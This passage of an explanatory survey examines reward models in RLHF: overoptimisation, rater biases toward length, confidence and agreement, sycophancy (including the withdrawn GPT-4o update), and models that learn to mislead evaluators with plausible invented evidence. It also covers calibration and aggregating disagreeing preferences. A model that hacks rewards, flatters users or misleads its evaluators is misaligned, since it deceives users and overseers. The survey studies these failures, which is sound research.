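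The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Both kinds of training extrapolate from a finite set of labels to answers the labels don't cover.

### What a gold model can't show about people

Most of these measurements rely on a gold reward model, a neural network that was trained on people's choices and makes errors of its own. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", which is correct. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score. But the best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer.

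The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from human preferences. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that learns to ramble counts as a success. Because the gold model replaces human raters, the experiments also leave out the raters' errors.

There is some evidence that the omission makes overoptimisation look milder than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same kind of preference data as the proxies, and with a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on those data. They found more decline when they used the language model. In Gao's experiments the gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made some of the same errors.

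A gold model is also more consistent than people. Gao's always labelled the same pair the same way, whereas InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed. Coste and Aouad imitated this disagreement by reversing labels at random, but human disagreement often follows differences in taste or knowledge. The general shape of the curve has appeared with several gold models and training methods, so it probably holds for human preferences too. The distance at which the gold reward peaks may not carry over, and a developer can find the peak for human preferences only by having people judge the policy's answers.

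## What raters reward besides correctness

In overoptimisation, a policy exploits differences between the reward model and its raters. Even a reward model that predicts its raters' choices accurately can make a policy's answers worse, because raters sometimes choose the worse answer. Collecting more comparisons or training a larger reward model won't fix this, and may only reproduce the raters' habits more exactly.

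InstructGPT's hedging on easy questions, such as the one about the cannonball and the pumpkin, may be an example. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedges because they told raters to reward epistemic humility, but they didn't measure how often it hedges or train another model under different instructions. They expected that having contractors find the model's worst answers, and adding those to the training data, could greatly reduce the problem.

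### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how raters' habits affect the reward model's scores and, through them, the policy. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, but the first part of the argument applies to any trait.

A mild preference among raters can more than triple how often a model endorses a user's false belief. Suppose the SFT model endorses the belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and raters choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies the SFT model's odds of endorsing the belief by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. It endorses the belief 29% of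 the time with $\beta = 1$ and 65% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$.

In general, let $A$ be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ changes the trait's frequency by

$$P_{\pi^*}(A) - P_{\text{SFT}}(A) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{SFT}}\big(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

where the covariance is over the SFT model's answers and $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over them. The trait spreads if answers that have it carry more weight $e^{r/\beta}$ on average than answers that don't. If the SFT model almost never endorses the false belief, the covariance is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

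It isn't enough that raters favour the trait in most pairs. Under light optimisation, what counts is the average of the log-odds over pairs that set an endorsing answer against a correcting one. If raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine such pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.41 - 4.60}{10} \approx -0.09$$

and training slightly reduces endorsement. All this assumes unlimited data and a policy that reaches the optimum, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

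### Length

Longer answers often contain more information, so raters have a good reason to like them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: the human comparisons from WebGPT, technical answers ranked by votes on Stack Exchange, and RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote both the good and bad answers. They grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the score had risen within each band.

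| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The policies in the last row were rewarded only for approaching a target length, and they did about as well as policies trained on the learned score. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and may favour long answers. That can't fully explain the result, because the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and pushed the policy towards fuller description.

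Raters are only partly responsible for the reward models' preference for length. In all three datasets, they chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores on WebGPT correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so it had evidently learned little besides length from those comparisons.

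Length control works, but its effect on answer quality depends on the data. Standardising the scores during PPO, by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128. Judges still preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's answers 49% of the time, so almost half the text had added practically nothing. With the same change, the figure was 46% on Stack Exchange and 41% on RLCD. No intervention during PPO kept answers as short as the SFT model's. Singhal and colleagues got a better result than balancing by changing how they trained the WebGPT reward model, which halved its correlation with length to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly to 62.5%.

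Later reward models also favor other surface traits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reward models and language model judges on pairs of answers that differ in one trait. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. When the trait was vagueness or jargon, their choices differed from people's more than half the time. The study traces such biases to imbalances in the training data, which the reward models exaggerate.

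### Confident wording

A rater notices an answer's tone at once but has to work to check its facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and had a separate group mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source did.

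Even the crowdworkers who marked errors were influenced by their general impression of an answer. The researchers sometimes showed them an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though the mismatch didn't make the facts less accurate and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms.

In a second experiment, a hidden instruction told the models to answer either with authority or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers estimated the true error rates by checking 300 answers for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without the instruction, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Ratings of assertiveness correlated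 with overall quality scores at 0.68.

The correlation doesn't show which causes which, and the researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But the hidden instruction varied the tone directly, which makes the result on missed errors more convincing. The evidence that such ratings make a trained model more assertive is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality, but it also differed from them in many other ways.

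OpenAI's contractors may have made InstructGPT too cautious, while these crowdworkers would probably have made a model too bold. Instructions can evidently change how much raters reward caution or boldness, but it is hard to tell from the ratings whether they now reward the right amount. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several worked examples and knowledgeable, trained annotators, but expect these to help only partly.

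### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters reward agreement with the user. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped, and no feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

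The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored answers to 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. It scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

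The 95% figure probably overstates the problem. Each sycophantic answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096, while the bare corrections gave no details, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of agreement from that of detail. The 45% figure is better evidence. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions grew harder, which suggests that collecting more of their labels wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

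The effects on finished answers were mixed. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced the repetition of mistakes. The researchers also made best-of-n answers less sycophantic, without retraining, by placing a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation before the reward model scored it.

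Shapira and colleagues found similar results with public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

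They propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the policy at the SFT model's 20%. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops the increase while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they didn't test this in training. The penalty also requires a program that detects agreement, and a policy may learn to endorse a belief in ways the program doesn't detect.

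### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

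OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes such as those involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

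Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a frank one, while the user signal scores it 0.7 above. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user signal 0.2, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.26 lower than the frank one's. With weights of 0.5 each, it is 0.10 higher, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good but didn't test for sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user data, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*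 (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over sycophancy even when user trials looked good. It did not publish a measurement of how much the thumbs ratings contributed, and it described its account as an early assessment.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions are especially prone to reward answers that agree with them, because a user who holds a misconception will tend to judge an answer that shares it as correct. The effect should be weaker for InstructGPT, since its contractors mostly ranked answers to other people's prompts.

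### How much sycophancy comes from preference labels

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether a user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the claim than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

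| Dataset | Raters | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people voted on answers to their own prompts and strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture about users who rate their own conversations, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using broader groups of annotators and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't favour agreement when the user needs correcting.

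Replacing raters with written rubrics doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. The same researchers used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on rubrics that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they chose as likely to encourage agreement. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that put less emphasis on those values.

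Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measured whether a model drops a correct answer under pressure, adopts the user's opinions, or flatters the user when giving personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The largest rise after SFT, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came during training on verifiable rewards.

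This seriously challenges the usual explanation, but the models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Also, stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of their SFT data, so raters' habits may have entered that way. Yang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations on preferred and rejected answers, and in all three families the preferred answers were more strongly associated with sycophancy. The labels therefore seem to lean towards agreement, even if training these models on them adds little to the sycophancy already there.

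### Wrong answers that convince people

Wrong answers are harder to notice when a policy learns to defend them well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's work on tasks with known answers, before and after reinforcement learning.

One task was QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using either a task-specific reward model or a general one. The task-specific model was trained on human judgments of such arguments, made without a time limit, and the general model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

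The other task was APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues designed a reward that imitated a rater. In a pilot study, people had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

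The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program. They could read the passage or run the code, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The table gives percentages before and after reinforcement learning, and the change in approval in percentage points. A false approval is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts.

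| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' wrong verdicts | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

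The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. Most evaluators' error rates rose, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, which had only ten evaluators.

Before training, the model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented statistics and selective quotations looked plausible. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%,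 but the evaluators caught only the original model's mistake.

When Wen and colleagues instead trained on the true answers, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior, not reinforcement learning in general. They also tested a detector based on a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

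The study has limits. The models were small, and raters had only three minutes with a passage that would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Real annotators may have more time, though their questions may also be harder. Part of the effect could also come from errors that the reward models made and the human raters didn't.

For question-answering data, the results weaken one of the main defences against overoptimisation, which is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's answers. Even if evaluators had accepted every correct answer, the gap in approval between right and wrong answers would have fallen from 59 percentage points to 35 with the task-specific reward model. New labels from the same people would carry less information about correctness when the developer needs it most. A developer who measured progress by approval would also have wrongly concluded that the policy had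 improved.

### Giving raters more help

References make an answer easier to check, as WebGPT's designers intended, but a reference helps only if the rater has time to look for what it leaves out. The evaluators in Wen's study had the whole passage and still accepted arguments that quoted it selectively.

Better-equipped raters produce better labels, as the Skywork-Reward-V2 annotators did once they had written guidance, search engines and language models. But that test didn't measure the effect of the language models separately, and the annotators weren't judging answers from a policy trained to convince them.

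Researchers have also proposed AI critics, models that point out errors in an answer before a person judges it. In other proposals, a model writes test cases, splits a task into parts a person can check, or debates another model in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most studies of such methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. Such errors matter most here because a critic that finds only obvious mistakes would miss the most persuasive wrong answers. A critic trained on the same raters' approval could also learn to be persuasive itself.

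### Stated confidence and guessing

A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time on answers it gives with 70% confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF make them less calibrated, even when accuracy improves.

The formula for the optimal policy shows one way this can happen. Suppose a calibrated SFT model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores it one point above the alternative, training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises its probability to 0.95, although it is still right only 70% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar explanation from earlier work, called preference collapse, in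 which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and ignores others that may be correct.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models used for PPO also gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. It tested two remedies. The first includes stated confidence in the reward model's training data, so that confidence raises the scores of good answers only. The second adjusts each score during PPO based on a running average of past scores. Both reduced calibration error, with overall performance similar to ordinary PPO.

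*One Bias After Another* (2026) tries to correct a trained reward model's preference for particular confidence levels. It finds directions in the network's internal activations that go with this preference, then removes them. Not every reward model needs this. In two based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the confidence they favoured already tracked correctness fairly well, and removing a direction from such a model may discard useful information.

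Like preference labels, training on verifiable rewards can contribute to overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that the average difference between confidence and accuracy on mathematics problems exceeded 0.3 for every model before this training, and that the training made overconfidence worse. When a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and anything else receives 0, expressing doubt is never rewarded. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same point about benchmarks. If "I don't know" scores zero, like a wrong answer, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose changing how existing benchmarks are marked. If a wrong answer lost one point, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

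A reward can also pay for honest confidence. Let the model state a confidence $q$, and subtract the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the Brier score. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The expected Brier penalty has slope $2(q-p)$ with respect to the stated confidence $q$, where $p$ is the true chance that the answer is correct, so the penalty is smallest when $q=p$. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares such rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models. Training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated ones. These rewards need a reliable verdict on each answer. If the verdict comes from raters who are easily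 convinced, the model will learn to state its chance of convincing them rather than its chance of being correct.

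## What a single score leaves out: disagreement, intensity and competing criteria

Raters weigh several qualities at once when they choose between answers, and a reward model reduces many raters' choices to one number per answer. Raters with enough time, knowledge and help would make fewer mistakes, but this reduction would lose information even if they made none.

### Three losses with perfect raters

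Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Every rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No scores can reproduce it, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693, no better than chance, while a model that could predict the two-thirds preference in each pair would reach 0.637.

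Preference labels also omit how strongly raters feel. Suppose 51% of raters slightly prefer A to B and 49% strongly prefer B. If a slight preference is worth 1 point and a strong one 10, B is better by 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1 = 4.39 points per person. The labels record only the shares, so the reward model scores A higher by log(51/49), or about 0.04. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so even this small lead is enough for it to choose A over B. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $(51/49)^{50}$, or about 7.4, so a policy that initially gave each answer half the time would give A 88% of the time.

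Finally, suppose one answer is correct but curt and another is friendly but wrong. If 60% of raters choose the correct one, the reward model should score it about 0.41 higher. That gap implies a rate at which friendliness makes up for an error, though nobody chose one. OpenAI's training instructions ranked helpfulness above truthfulness without specifying a rate. A developer who later wants correctness to count for more can't reweight the score, because it combines correctness and friendliness into one number.

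### Why real raters disagree

InstructGPT's labels couldn't show whether annotators disagreed because of a mistake or a difference in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair. After setting aside ties and purely slight preferences, it found that annotators still disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

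The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the causes of disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. Differences in length contributed in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous requests contributed in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. In one pair, the two answers explained Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels, so which was better depended on the reader.

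When annotators split evenly on a pair of answers, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest if both answers get the same score. But the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained favoured one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Equal scores would still be ambiguous, because they can mean that everyone finds the two answers equally good or that half the raters dislike each one. Language model judges also fail to reflect disagreement. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 74% of divisive pairs and 73% of pairs with high agreement.

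### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces many such problems to hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion the rater had in mind.

They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and an answer ties with itself, the Borda count is the average

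$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible answers. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The reason is short. Where the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

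Suppose $a$ won more often than $c$ but had no higher score. Then $a$'s predicted chance of beating any given rival would be no higher than $c$'s, so the predicted win totals couldn't match the actual ones.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which a single score ranks first an option that most people would not choose. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Over all pairs, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model puts red first, even though three of the five people prefer blue to either alternative. The paper calls this counterintuitive, though one could defend red as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last.

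The result is harder to defend because removing green, which is nobody's first choice, makes blue win 3 to 2. A reward model's ranking can therefore depend on which other answers the developer sampled. The three people who prefer blue could also make it win by lying and ranking red last. Red would then win 4 comparisons, green 5 and blue 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand the rule have an incentive to misreport this way.

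The Borda count also does not measure average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, the reward model learns to leave it out, although the other 20% may need it to afford college. Averaging the benefit across all users would favour including it.

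The researchers prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the average from the same labels, even with unlimited comparisons. The standard method does rank answers by average benefit when raters' individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. That may be roughly true of small differences in taste, but it is plainly false in the Pell Grant example. The researchers also acknowledge that averaging is risky because it gives great influence to people with extreme preferences.

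### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit a training method can lose in the worst case. They let each user value every answer between 0 and 1 and choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is that user's valuation and a larger $k$ means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average divided by the average it delivers, for the least favourable population. When each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

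$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

With $k = 5$, users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5, so a method achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average for some populations.

Standard RLHF can lose about twice as much when $k$ is large. With a limit on the KL divergence, its worst case grows exponentially with $k$. Without that limit, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice the expression above. These results describe populations constructed to be difficult, and a real developer's loss may be far smaller.

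The guarantees depend on raters being inconsistent, because perfectly consistent choices don't show how strong a preference is. A person with a slight preference often picks the other answer, so weak preferences partly cancel out. If the 51% in the earlier example chose A only 55% of the time and the 49% always chose B, A would win 28% of comparisons and B would rank first.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

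Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had to be trained on somebody's preferences. The training data reflected those of the contractors, the researchers and the customers who wrote most of the prompts. A customer's interests can differ from its users', for instance if it wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. The customers also weren't representative of the public, because OpenAI had picked most of them from a waiting list that began with its own employees and was therefore skewed towards their networks.

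"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says that nobody can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once, and that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, the paper suggests giving more weight to labelers from that group. It also suggests models that adapt to the preferences of different groups, though someone would still have to decide which groups.

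By default, training on pooled labels gives each comparison the same weight, whoever made it. The five contractors who supplied about half of WebGPT's data therefore had about half the influence on its reward model.

### Scores with a spread

One remedy is for the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer. In the simplest version of distributional preference learning, answer $a$ gets a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers it to $b$ is

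$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread marks an answer that raters see very differently. A cautious developer can then rank answers by a low percentile. If one answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has 1.2 and 1.0, the second has the better mean, but their first percentiles are 0.53 and −1.13.

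Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A model trained on both sets has no input showing which criterion a rater used. They tested the model on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The distributional model in the table is a second version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores.

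| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer (%) | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, ranked by first percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Ranking by the low percentile roughly halved the standard model's error on jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness by two points. The model trained on harmlessness alone did much better on jailbreaks, so knowing which criterion each label refers to helps more than detecting a conflict afterwards. Ranking by a low percentile would also penalise a true answer that many raters reject.

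Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on every annotator's label and on the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, their model picked the preferred answer as often as a standard model did (66%). They then tested whether the models could tell divisive pairs from pairs with high agreement, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The standard model scored 0.46 and theirs scored 0.62. On HelpSteer2, their best distributional model reached 0.65. Their models therefore detect divisive pairs better than guessing does, but only weakly, and a developer who relied on them would miss many such pairs.

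Comparisons don't fully determine the spread of scores, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse quality labels, which require extra annotation.

### Asking how much better

A developer can also ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Labels such as "slightly better" have brought small, inconsistent gains. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) suggests that one reason is that these labels don't specify how many slight improvements are worth one large one. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The labelers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

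The proof that plain comparisons aren't enough needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes better prose on the other prompt. One developer cares more about the medical answer and another cares more about the prose. Both would label each pair of answers identically, so any algorithm trained only on these labels must choose the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

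To use the payments, Whitfill and Slocum replaced DPO's loss with the squared difference between the implied reward gap and the stated amount. In one test, labelers judged two simple models that differed on only three prompts. The new method favoured the model they preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real payments, it produced the preferred answer about as often as DPO did (51.6% against 51.1%). When the results were weighted by payment, so that more important answers counted for more, the new method led by 56.7% to 52.8%. DPO did better on style, by 66.7% to 55.6%.

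The amounts were hypothetical, so people may have named sums they wouldn't pay. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This corrects for different habits with money, but it assumes that everyone's preferences vary equally in strength, which would hide the difference that matters in the Pell Grant example.

### A score for each criterion

Scoring each criterion separately keeps the trade-off between them visible. Suppose the curt answer gets 1 for correctness and 0.2 for friendliness, and the friendly one gets 0 and 0.9. With a weight of $w$ on correctness and $1-w$ on friendliness, the curt answer wins whenever $w$ exceeds about 0.41. A developer can see how the choice of $w$ affects the result, debate it and change it without collecting new labels. Fine-grained rewards for question answering combine separate scores in this way, using weights the researchers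 chose.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2. ArmoRM takes the idea further by scoring 19 objectives and combining them with weights that depend on the prompt, as *reward-lens* (2026) describes. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the 8-billion-parameter model, reports an overall RewardBench score of 89.0. Training the part that scores the objectives meant fitting a single linear layer on a frozen network, which a CPU can do. However, a trained network sets the weights, so the developer still doesn't specify how to trade one objective against another.

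Training can set a limit on one criterion instead of weighting it against another. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports experiments with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Training raises the helpfulness score while holding the harm score down, using a multiplier that increases whenever harm exceeds its limit. The resulting models were significantly better on both criteria than models trained on a single preference label. This method requires a second round of labelling, and researchers must choose the criteria beforehand, so any criterion they leave out, such as clarity, gets no score.

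### Scores for groups and individuals

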